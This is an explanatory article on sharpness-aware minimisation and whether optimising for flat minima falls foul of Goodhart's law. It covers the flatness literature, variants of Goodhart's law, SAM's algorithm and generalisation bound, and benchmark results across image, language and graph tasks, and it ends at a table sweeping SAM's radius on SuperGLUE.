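# Sharpness-aware minimisation and Goodhart's law: what happens when flatness becomes the training target

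## Flat minima, generalisation and Goodhart's law

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains neural networks by looking for settings of the weights where the error stays low even if the weights change slightly. Researchers call such settings flat, and flat networks have often done better than sharp ones on data outside the training set. Much of the early work treated flatness as a diagnostic to measure after training, whereas SAM makes it part of the training objective. Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Experiments can test whether this happens to flatness, but the answer also depends on what counts as a failure.

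### Loss, curvature and generalisation

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Training changes the weights to reduce the training loss, the average error over the training examples. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, which is 0.13 if the first class is correct. Multiplying both logits by five then reduces the loss to about 0.00005 without changing the predicted class.

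Test loss is the same average over examples that training did not use. Generalisation means performance on such examples, and the generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. A network with a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.40 has a gap of 0.35. A small gap does not by itself make a network good. A network with a training loss of 0.50 and a test loss of 0.60 has a gap of only 0.10, but it performs worse on the test examples.

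A regulariser is any addition to training that discourages some solutions in the hope of better generalisation. For example, a model with a single weight w and training loss (w − 3)² has its minimum at w = 3. Adding a penalty kw² on large weights moves the minimum to 3/(1 + k). If the test loss is (w − 2.5)², a penalty of k = 0.2 gives the best weight, 2.5. A penalty of k = 3 reduces the weight to 0.75 and gives a test loss of 3.06, compared with 0.25 without a penalty.

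The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For two weights a and b with loss ½(100a² + b²), the gradient at a = 0.1, b = 1 is (10, 1). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast those slopes change. Here it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue (λmax), which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, is 100. Its trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along each weight's axis, is 101.

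Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights move slightly. At the minimum in this example, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b. The neighbourhood loss is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, where ρ is called the perturbation radius. Close to a minimum, the worst rise is roughly ½ρ²λmax. The average rise over random directions is ½ρ² times the trace divided by the number of weights, which is 0.25 in this example when ρ is 0.1. In a network with millions of weights and a few steep directions, the worst rise can be large while the average is tiny.

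### Flat minima before SAM

The classic argument for flatness is that flat minima take fewer bits to describe. In their 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reasoned that weights can be specified less precisely at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. For a weight between −1 and 1, specifying the value to within ±0.25 takes 2 bits, and specifying it to within about ±0.001 takes 10. Under the minimum description length principle, a network that needs fewer bits is simpler and should overfit less. The journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), adds a Bayesian form of the argument.

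Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's work on flat minima already included a training method, although histories of the subject tend to describe it as an explanation of why some networks generalise. They defined a box around each acceptable setting of the weights, within which the training error stayed tolerable. Their algorithm minimised the training error plus λB, where B is the number of bits needed to describe the weights and λ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts to keep the training error tolerable or falling. A larger box means a smaller B.

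One of their experiments used 200 noisy training points in two classes, with 5 per cent of the labels wrong. The noise made 9.27 per cent the lowest achievable error. Ten ordinary networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained for flatness ended at most 0.25 points above it. This is an early success for flatness as a target, but it is hard to interpret. The ordinary networks kept changing their weights to fit the outliers, so the two groups probably did not reach the same training error. The flat networks had also shut off all but one of their hidden units, so the experiment does not separate the effect of flatness from that of a smaller network.

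Flatness became a widely used diagnostic through work on batch size, the number of examples used to estimate each gradient. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues investigated why large batches, which suit parallel hardware, gave worse test accuracy. They trained six networks with batches of 256 and with batches of a tenth of the training set, five times each, until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they let every weight w move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1), used ten steps of a standard optimiser to search for the highest training loss within these limits, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

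| Network and data | Training accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Test accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.66 / 99.92 | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 99.99 / 98.35 | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 99.89 / 99.66 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.6 / 707 |
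| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 / 99.99 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99.56 / 99.88 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.9 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10 / 99.57 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.8 / 422 |

The deep CIFAR-10 network gives the clearest comparison, because its small-batch and large-batch versions had the same training accuracy. The large-batch version was about a hundred times sharper and scored two points lower on test accuracy. In all six rows, the large-batch version was sharper and less accurate on the test set, but the size of the accuracy loss did not track the increase in sharpness. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose ninefold and accuracy fell by three points. Keskar and colleagues also found that the sharp solutions were steep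 in only about 5 per cent of the space.

Their explanation was that small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise knocks the weights out of narrow basins but not wide ones. A second experiment fits this account. They trained a network with small batches, saved it after every epoch (one pass through the data), and continued training each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended up sharp and inaccurate. Later copies ended up flatter and did better on test data, apparently because the small-batch phase had already found a flat region.

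Sharpness tracked test accuracy less well under the remedies they tried. With heavy data augmentation (random shifts, rotations and reflections of the training images), the large-batch deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26 per cent on test data, about level with the small-batch network's 89.82, but its sharpness was still 469. On the speech task, a method that works longer on each batch before moving on raised large-batch test accuracy from 59.45 to 61.94 per cent, but sharpness also rose, from 311 to 928. Sharpness could therefore mislead about generalisation even before anyone trained on it at scale.

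The claim that sharpness causes the drop in accuracy from large-batch training has also been challenged directly. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined the same drop, and a later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), reports the counter-argument that large-batch training makes fewer weight updates and that adapting the number of updates can remove the drop completely. The survey also cites ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no drop in accuracy. If the counter-argument is right, batch size affected test accuracy partly through the number of updates, and sharpness may have been a symptom.

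Keskar and colleagues also wrote down an objective that targets flatness directly by choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss within a distance ε of them. They judged that it would take too much computation for deep networks. A few years later, SAM made an approximation to it practical.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, presented the law in a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper the following year. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

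Neither sentence explains why the regularity collapses, and the remedy depends on the cause. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four causes. In their basic model, someone cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and keeps the options whose M exceeds a threshold.

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus noise, so choosing a high M also selects for high noise. The flattest of a thousand trained networks is probably better than average on new data, but part of its flatness comes from factors unrelated to generalisation. Its test accuracy will therefore be lower than extrapolating from the correlation would predict. The effect is mild, but unavoidable with any imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It rates this variant the easiest to overcome,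 since Bayesian reasoning can be used to discount the proxy by the right amount.

The extremal variant is harder to foresee. Selection pushes into a region where the relationship between M and G no longer holds, either because it was only an approximation or because a different process governs the extremes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, wind speed varies with height differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer. The evidence that flat networks generalise came from networks trained in the ordinary way. Optimising directly for flatness could reach solutions that ordinary training never visits, and the earlier correlation is no evidence that those generalise. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and warns that the relationship can change abruptly.

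Causal failures arise when an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, which can happen if the two move together only because another factor drives both. The learning rate, the size of each training step, may be such a factor. A larger one could steer training away from sharp regions and also improve test error through a separate mechanism. Batch size may be another, given the dispute over Keskar's results. If so, an algorithm that lowers sharpness directly would be doing what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. Some changes to a neural network's weights are a clear example, because they alter sharpness but leave the network's function exactly the same.

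Adversarial failures require a second party with its own aims. The standard example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A training algorithm has no aims of its own, so this variant has little bearing on SAM. It would matter if, for example, a buyer paid for flat networks and a supplier rescaled the weights to pass a flatness test.

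### When strong optimisation does harm

A small calculation shows how gentle the regressional case is. Let the goal G and the noise ξ be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let M = G + ξ. The expected goal at a given value of the proxy is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m/2.

A model selected at M = 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2, and the other half of its score is noise. Its expected quality is still two standard deviations above average. M overstates the gain, but expected quality always rises with M, so a model at M = 6 would be expected to be better still.

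The proxy does become worse at ranking the models that pass selection. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 over all models but below 0.3 among those with M above 4. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for this pattern, in which the correlation tends to zero while the goal keeps rising. They show that it still holds when goal and noise are jointly normal and correlated, provided the goal varies more than the noise.

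This reassurance depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, kept the model M = G + ξ but changed the tail of the discrepancy ξ, which determines how often very large values occur. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponential discrepancy, optimisation helps up to a point, after which more of it adds nothing. They call this weak Goodhart. With a power-law discrepancy, where huge errors are much more common, the expected goal rises and then falls back to its level without optimisation. While it falls, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top candidates, which they call strong Goodhart.

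This happens because poor candidates that pass the threshold tend to overshoot it further than good ones. A poor candidate needs more noise to pass, and under a power law with exponent β, noise that exceeds x does so by x/(β − 2) on average. The highest scores therefore go disproportionately to poor candidates. With exponential noise, the average overshoot is the same however much noise a candidate needed, so the correlation is zero. Under a power law, quality also hardly affects the chance of passing an extreme threshold. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 100, a perfect candidate is only about 1.03 times as likely to pass as a worthless one.

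El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for the heavy-tailed cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the proxy stays excellent under strong selection.

The effect of optimisation depends on more than the tail of the discrepancy, because the discrepancy may itself depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a case in which the discrepancy has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst, and optimisation drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi built another in which large discrepancies occur with low values of the goal, so the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the tail is lighter.

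El-Mhamdi and Hoang say their model covers the weights of a neural network, with accuracy on unseen data as the goal. For SAM, M would be flatness and ξ the part of flatness unrelated to generalisation. The model fits SAM only loosely, because gradient training does not draw networks from a fixed distribution and keep the best, and because sharpness at a minimum cannot fall below zero, which limits how far it can be reduced. The model still helps identify the right quantity to study, which is how much flatness a network can gain without generalising any better. That quantity may be very large for some measures of sharpness if rescaling the weights can change sharpness by orders of magnitude without changing the network's function.

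In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to measure the harm from optimising a proxy reward. They trained agents on the proxy at increasing optimisation pressure and tracked the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure, the normalised drop height, is the fall in true reward from its peak to its final value. An agent whose true reward climbs to 0.8 and finishes at 0.6 has a drop of 0.2. The experiments covered grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with 30,400 data points, and a drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of them.

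### A test for a Goodhart failure in flatness

One can measure the drop height for SAM by training at several values of ρ, plotting test accuracy against ρ, and subtracting the accuracy at the largest ρ from the peak. Test accuracy will nearly always drop if ρ goes high enough, so the drop alone is weak evidence about flatness. In the one-weight example, raising the penalty from k = 0.2 to k = 3 made the weight smaller, as intended, but it raised the training loss from 0.25 to 5.06 as well as the test loss from 0 to 3.06. The penalty had stopped the model from fitting the data, as any regulariser will at some strength. With SAM, when ρ is large enough, no useful setting of the weights keeps the loss low across the whole neighbourhood, so training leads to flatter weights that fit the data less well.

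Here, a Goodhart failure means specifically that flatness improves and the network still fits its training data, but performance on new data stalls or gets worse. Detecting one requires checking whether sharpness fell, whether held-out performance rose, and whether the training loss was comparable with that of the network trained without the flatness objective.

| Sharpness | Held-out performance | Training loss | Reading |
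|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Better | Comparable | Flatness may have helped |
| Lower | No better, or worse | Comparable | Goodhart failure |
| Lower | Worse | Higher | Too strong a regulariser; says little about flatness |
| Not lower | Better | Any | The gain has another cause |

The first row uses "may" because a training method that lowers sharpness usually changes other things too, and one of those could cause the gain.

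Training loss also has to be comparable because sharpness itself depends on it. For a two-class softmax, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.105 at the logits of 2 and 0 used earlier, and about 0.00005 at 10 and 0. Two networks at different training losses may therefore differ greatly in measured sharpness merely because one is more confident on its training examples. The comparison is easiest between networks that fit every training example, as in the deep CIFAR-10 row of Keskar's results. Where training stops well short of a perfect fit, it is fairer to compare networks at the same training loss, even if they took different numbers of steps to reach it.

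## Sharpness-aware minimisation and its benchmark results

Keskar and colleagues had judged that searching for the highest loss near the weights during training would take too much computation. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the search with a single step along the gradient. Their algorithm needs about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and it lowered test error on nearly all the image benchmarks they tried.

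### The objective

SAM looks for the weights w that minimise

max{L(w + ε) : ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} + λ‖w‖²

Here L is the training loss, ε is a change to the weights and ‖ε‖ is its length. The first term is the neighbourhood loss, and the second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. The neighbourhood loss equals L(w) plus the sharpness, so a solution with a higher training loss can have a lower neighbourhood loss if it is flat enough.

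Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With ρ = 0.1, the neighbourhood loss is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 for the first and 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.105 for the second, so SAM favours the second even though it fits the training data less well. When ρ is below about 0.045, SAM favours the first. The radius therefore determines how much weight flatness gets relative to training loss.

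### The algorithm

To find the worst nearby point cheaply, Foret and colleagues treat the loss as a straight slope within the neighbourhood. A small change ε then raises the loss by about ε·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient. Among all changes of length ρ, the one that raises it most points along the gradient:

ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖

Training also needs the gradient of the loss at this perturbed point, L(w + ε). Because ε depends on w, the chain rule gives two terms. The first is the ordinary gradient evaluated at w + ε, and the second contains the derivative of ε with respect to w, which involves the Hessian. Foret and colleagues drop the second term to save time. They compared training with and without it on a small CIFAR-10 network. The updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and then diverged. The version without the second term reached the lower test error, and they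 could not explain why.

Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
3. Set ε = ρg/‖g‖ and move temporarily to w + ε.
4. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at w + ε.
5. Return to w and take an ordinary training step with g′ in place of g, so that w becomes w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

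For example, the loss L = ½(10w₁² + w₂²) has curvature 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. At (0.1, 1) its gradient is (1, 1), so with ρ = 0.1 the perturbation ε is about (0.071, 0.071). At the perturbed point, (0.171, 1.071), the gradient is about (1.71, 1.07). An ordinary step would move both weights by the same amount. The SAM step moves w₁ 71 per cent further and w₂ only 7 per cent further, because the gradient changes fastest where the curvature is high. Keeping the dropped term would have given a gradient of about (1.93, 1.05), which points slightly more along w₁.

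The step uses the gradient from one point to update the weights at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that this need not reduce the neighbourhood loss. They argue that it tends to work because the gradient at the perturbed point usually points closer to the highest nearby loss than the local gradient does. This is true in the example, where the highest loss within 0.1 of the starting point lies about 29 degrees from the w₁ axis. The local gradient points at 45 degrees and the SAM gradient at 32.

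Curvature accounts for only a small part of the objective in this example. The perturbation raises the loss by 0.169, from 0.55 to 0.719. The slope contributes ρ‖∇L‖ = 0.141 of that rise, and the curvature contributes 0.028. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same decomposition to neural networks in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*. They argue that SAM mostly penalises the length of the gradient, and that the curvature term becomes comparable in size only late in training, when gradients are small.

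Under SAM, curvature keeps the weights from settling near a minimum. Consider a single weight with curvature 100, a learning rate of 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. SAM uses the steeper gradient at a point 0.1 further from the minimum, so it overshoots and ends up alternating between 0.1 and −0.1, where the loss is 0.5. With a curvature of 1, it alternates between about 0.0005 and −0.0005. The algorithm never compares two distant minima as the objective does, but it is much less stable in the sharp one.

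The second gradient roughly doubles the time each step takes. Mastromichalakis (2026), in *Temperon*, measured a factor of 1.97 when fine-tuning a language model. Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, cut the extra time to about 25 per cent by computing the first gradient on a quarter of each batch. Using SAM only late in training also saves time. On four image datasets, Mastromichalakis used it for only the last 57 of 100 epochs and matched or exceeded the test accuracy of using it throughout. This fits the argument that curvature matters mainly near the end of training.

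### The generalisation bound

Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a theorem that limits the loss on new data in terms of the neighbourhood loss. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of weights and L_new(w) the expected loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

L_new(w) ≤ max{L(w + ε) : ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} + √( [k log(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(log n / k))²) + 4 log(n/δ) + Õ(1)] / (n − 1) )

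where Õ(1) stands for smaller, logarithmic terms. The theorem has a technical condition, which is that adding Gaussian noise to the weights must not reduce the expected loss on new data. Foret and colleagues expect this of a trained network but not of arbitrary weights.

The square-root term in the bound grows with the size of the weights relative to the neighbourhood radius ρ. A larger radius shrinks this term but raises the neighbourhood loss, so increasing ρ does not always tighten the bound. Since the exact form of the term depends heavily on the details of the proof, Foret and colleagues replaced it with weight decay in the objective.

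The proof belongs to a family called PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average loss of a random cloud of networks. It has three main steps.

1. Surround w with a Gaussian cloud of weights, and compare it with a cloud centred on zero that does not depend on the training data. With high probability, the average loss on new data over the first cloud is at most its average training loss plus a penalty for the distance between the clouds. The size of the weights enters through this penalty.
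2. Use the technical condition to replace the cloud's average loss on new data with the loss of the single network at w.
3. Make the cloud narrow enough that nearly all of it lies within ρ of w, and replace its average training loss with the highest training loss in that neighbourhood, plus a small correction.

Only the last step uses the worst case, and it loosens the bound by replacing the average loss around w with the maximum. The average can be far lower than the maximum when only a few directions are steep. The argument therefore supports aiming for a low average loss around w at least as well as it supports aiming for a low maximum, as SAM does.

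A bound of this kind also does not show that flatness causes generalisation. It limits how high the loss on new data can be, but a sharp network with a high bound may still do better on new data than a flat one with a low bound. Lowering the bound guarantees an improvement only if it falls below the loss the network already had on new data.

For large networks the ceiling is far too high for that, so the case for SAM has to rest on experiments. With a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the bound is trivially true whenever ‖w‖ exceeds ρ√(e^(4n/k) − 1). In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained a network with 87 million weights on the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet. The trained weights had a norm ‖w‖ of 269, so the bound could be non-trivial only if ρ were above about 1,100. Foret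 and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5. Training the same network with SAM increased the norm to 354, which makes the weight-norm term in the bound larger at any given ρ, yet test accuracy rose by five points.

### The 2020 experiments

The original experiments were fair to the baseline. SAM uses two gradients per step, so Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better baseline score. On the CIFAR datasets, they chose the learning rate and weight decay before adding SAM, then used a held-out tenth of the training set to pick ρ from six values. They trained each CIFAR and ImageNet configuration five times. The table gives the mean test errors for networks trained from scratch. AutoAugment is a learned recipe for altering the training images, and ShakeDrop is a regulariser that injects noise into the network.

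| Network and training | Data | Error without SAM (%) | Error with SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| WideResNet, AutoAugment, 1,800 epochs | CIFAR-100 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | CIFAR-100 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| PyramidNet, ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, 100 epochs | ImageNet | 22.9 | 22.5 |
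| ResNet-50, 200 epochs | ImageNet | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| ResNet-152, 200 epochs | ImageNet | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-152, 400 epochs | ImageNet | 20.9 | 18.4 |

The 10.3 per cent error on CIFAR-100 was, to Foret and colleagues' knowledge, a record for that dataset without additional training data. These results now matter mainly as early evidence that targeting flatness could help already heavily tuned networks. The gain was largest where other regularisation was weakest. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut PyramidNet's error by 5.1 percentage points with basic augmentation but by only 0.3 points with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment.

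At equal computation, SAM's gains on ImageNet are smaller, but most remain. ResNet-152 had an error of 19.2 per cent after 100 epochs with SAM, against 20.3 per cent after 200 ordinary epochs. The exception is ResNet-50, which had an error of 22.5 per cent after 100 epochs with SAM and 22.3 per cent after 200 ordinary epochs. When training was extended from 200 to 400 epochs, the ordinary ResNet-152 began to overfit and its error rose, while the SAM version improved slightly.

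Foret and colleagues also checked that SAM reduces sharpness. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, λmax at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

### Where later tests found gains

Later results range from gains of eleven points to small losses. The broadest comparison is *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022), which tested SAM on 42 tasks and chose ρ for each on held-out data. The table shows the range of results, with each task scored on its own metric from 0 to 100.

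| Network and task | Without SAM | With SAM | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer, ImageNet | 66.4 | 77.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 74.6 | 79.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.5 | 79.3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 57.0 | 62.8 | Chen and Zhou |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.6 | 80.9 | Chen and Zhou |
| T5 Base, SuperGLUE | 75.3 | 78.5 | Bahri and colleagues |
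| T5 Large, SuperGLUE | 84.3 | 84.6 | Bahri and colleagues |
| RoBERTa, average of four GLUE tasks | 80.5 | 79.5 | Mastromichalakis |
| GCN, predicting citations | 79.5 | 80.8 | Kaddour and colleagues |
| GraphSAGE, predicting citations | 82.0 | 81.6 | Kaddour and colleagues |

SAM produced the largest gains in networks with few built-in assumptions about images. A convolutional network such as ResNet applies the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate, and an MLP-Mixer does this with even less structure. Both need more data than a convolutional network, and SAM helped them most when data was scarce. With a quarter of ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found gains of 14.4 points for the transformer and 25.6 for the Mixer. When they pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, the gains fell to 1.4 and 2.3.

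Part of the transformer's 5.3-point gain reflects a weak baseline, because Chen and colleagues had removed the strong data augmentation normally used with these networks. With augmentation restored, the transformer's accuracy was 79.6 per cent without SAM and 81.5 per cent with it, a gain of 1.9 points. ResNet-152 gained 0.1 points under the same conditions.

The 2026 results from Chen and Zhou suggest that SAM still helps standard image networks. It beat ordinary training in all nine pairings of three networks with three datasets. However, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM first and reused those settings for ordinary training where they could. This reverses the 2020 procedure and probably widens SAM's lead. In audio, *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) also reports lower error with SAM on unfamiliar datasets for nearly all the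 detectors it tested.

The evidence is noisier on language tasks. Bahri and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model that handles every task by turning one text into another, in four sizes from 77 million to 3 billion weights. SAM raised the overall score at every size on SuperGLUE and GLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. But they ran each configuration only once and reported the best checkpoint saved during training. They also chose ρ on SuperGLUE itself, which meant they tried SAM several times on that benchmark but ordinary training only once.

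They reused the same radii for question answering without further tuning, which makes those results better evidence. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SAM raised the share of exactly correct answers from 18.1 to 20.6 per cent for the Base model and from 27.5 to 28.8 per cent for the largest. It also helped when they kept only 5 per cent of the SuperGLUE training data, increasing the Base model's score from 52.9 to 56.7.

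Results conflict for a smaller language model, RoBERTa-base. Kaddour and colleagues found higher average scores with SAM on seven of eight GLUE tasks. Mastromichalakis fine-tuned the same model on four of those tasks, with five random seeds each, and SAM at ρ = 0.05 did worse than ordinary training on all four. Smaller values of ρ removed the deficit but brought no gain. On these four tasks, Kaddour and colleagues reported gains of 0.4 to 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.2 to 1.2, so a modest benefit would be hard to distinguish from chance.

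SAM's average score was higher than the baseline's in 33 of Kaddour and colleagues' 42 tasks, lower in eight and equal in one. Only 17 of the 33 gains are more than twice their standard error. Many of the others come from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. SAM did worst on graph data, such as networks of interacting proteins or of papers that cite each other. By their count, it beat the baseline in only four of twelve graph tasks. Changing only the architecture could also change the outcome, as the two citation rows in the table show.

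They examined one failure closely, a GraphSAGE network that predicts the functions of proteins. SAM did about as well as Adam, the ordinary optimiser. Along the line in weight space between the two solutions, the point with the lowest training loss was a poor guide to the point with the lowest test loss. This undermines a common explanation of why flatness helps, which is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, so a wide basin still covers the minimum after the shift. If the two losses have unrelated minima, a wide basin in the training loss does not protect against a high test loss. SAM and Adam also seemed to reach the same test-loss basin, whereas in two tasks where SAM helped, it had found a different training-loss basin from the ordinary optimiser.

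### Whether the gains follow from flatness

A better score with SAM is evidence for the benefit of flatness only if sharpness fell and the training loss stayed comparable. Chen and colleagues measured both on ImageNet. They also measured the average training loss after adding random noise to the weights, which captures flatness in a typical direction rather than the steepest one.

| Network | λmax | Training loss | Training loss with noisy weights | Accuracy (%) |
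|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-152, SAM | 42.0 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3 |
| Vision transformer | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6 |
| Vision transformer, SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9 |
| Vision transformer, strong augmentation | 1659.3 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 79.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 1644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4 |
| MLP-Mixer, SAM | 22.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4 |

SAM reduced λmax in all three architectures, by a factor of more than 70 in the Mixer. But only ResNet-152 kept a comparable training loss, and its accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The Mixer's training loss more than doubled. The Mixer had been overfitting badly, and any regulariser that stopped it from fitting the training set so closely might have helped, so the largest gains are the hardest to attribute to flatness.

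The transformer with strong augmentation is a useful comparison with the SAM version because their training losses were close. Its λmax was about 80 times SAM's and more than double the plain transformer's, yet its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than SAM's. A low λmax was not necessary for good generalisation here. The SAM and augmented versions both had a much lower loss under random noise than the plain transformer, so average flatness fits these results better than worst-case flatness. SAM also changed other properties that could have mattered. In the Mixer, for instance, it greatly reduced the share of active neurons in the first few layers.

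Weight averaging trains a network in the ordinary way and averages the weights from many points late in the run, without the second gradient that SAM needs. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, Kaddour and colleagues found that flatter solutions were more accurate. Ordinary training gave a λmax of 673 and an accuracy of 80.9 per cent. Weight averaging cut λmax to 265 and raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while SAM cut it to 237 and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Averaging the weights of a SAM run gave a λmax of 117 and an accuracy 2.2 points above ordinary training.

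The pattern did not hold for summarising computer code. Weight averaging left λmax almost unchanged, at 16.8 against 16.7 for ordinary training, while SAM lowered it to 11.3. But averaging improved the score by 0.7 to 0.8 points on the two networks tested, and SAM by only 0.4 to 0.6. By the test for a Goodhart failure, the gain from averaging had a cause other than flatness. SAM's gain may have involved flatness, but its solution had a much higher training loss than the ordinary one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of flatness.

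Averaging the weights can also give most of SAM's benefit with less computation. In one comparison in *EMASAM* (2026), ordinary training reached 69.2 per cent accuracy, SAM 71.2 and a running average of the weights 71.0.

More data also improves generalisation, but apparently not by making minima flatter. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that networks trained on larger datasets tend to end in sharper minima than those trained on smaller ones. In the same study, SAM found flatter minima and modestly improved accuracy. Flatness may therefore be one of several routes to better generalisation. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) similarly notes in its summary of the literature that the sharpness of the final solution does not consistently predict generalisation.

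### How choosing ρ limits the pressure on flatness

Most of these benchmarks apply only moderate pressure to the proxy, because researchers try several values of the radius ρ and keep the one with the best validation score. If a larger radius makes the network flatter but less accurate, they discard it during tuning. The published result therefore comes from near the peak of the curve of accuracy against ρ, where harm from too much pressure should be small. Such results show that some pressure towards flatness can help, but they are weak evidence about what happens when the pressure increases.

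Tuning may also explain why SAM rarely hurt performance much in Kaddour and colleagues' benchmark, where its effects ranged from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 2.33. The smallest radius ρ they tried was 0.01, which makes SAM close to ordinary training, so they could nearly switch it off on tasks where it did not help. By contrast, Mastromichalakis initially fixed ρ at 0.05 for every fine-tuning task and saw a loss of 2.2 points on one of them.

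Bahri and colleagues published a full sweep of ρ for T5 Base on SuperGLUE, which shows what lies beyond the peak.

| ρ | 0 (no SAM) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE score | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.6 |

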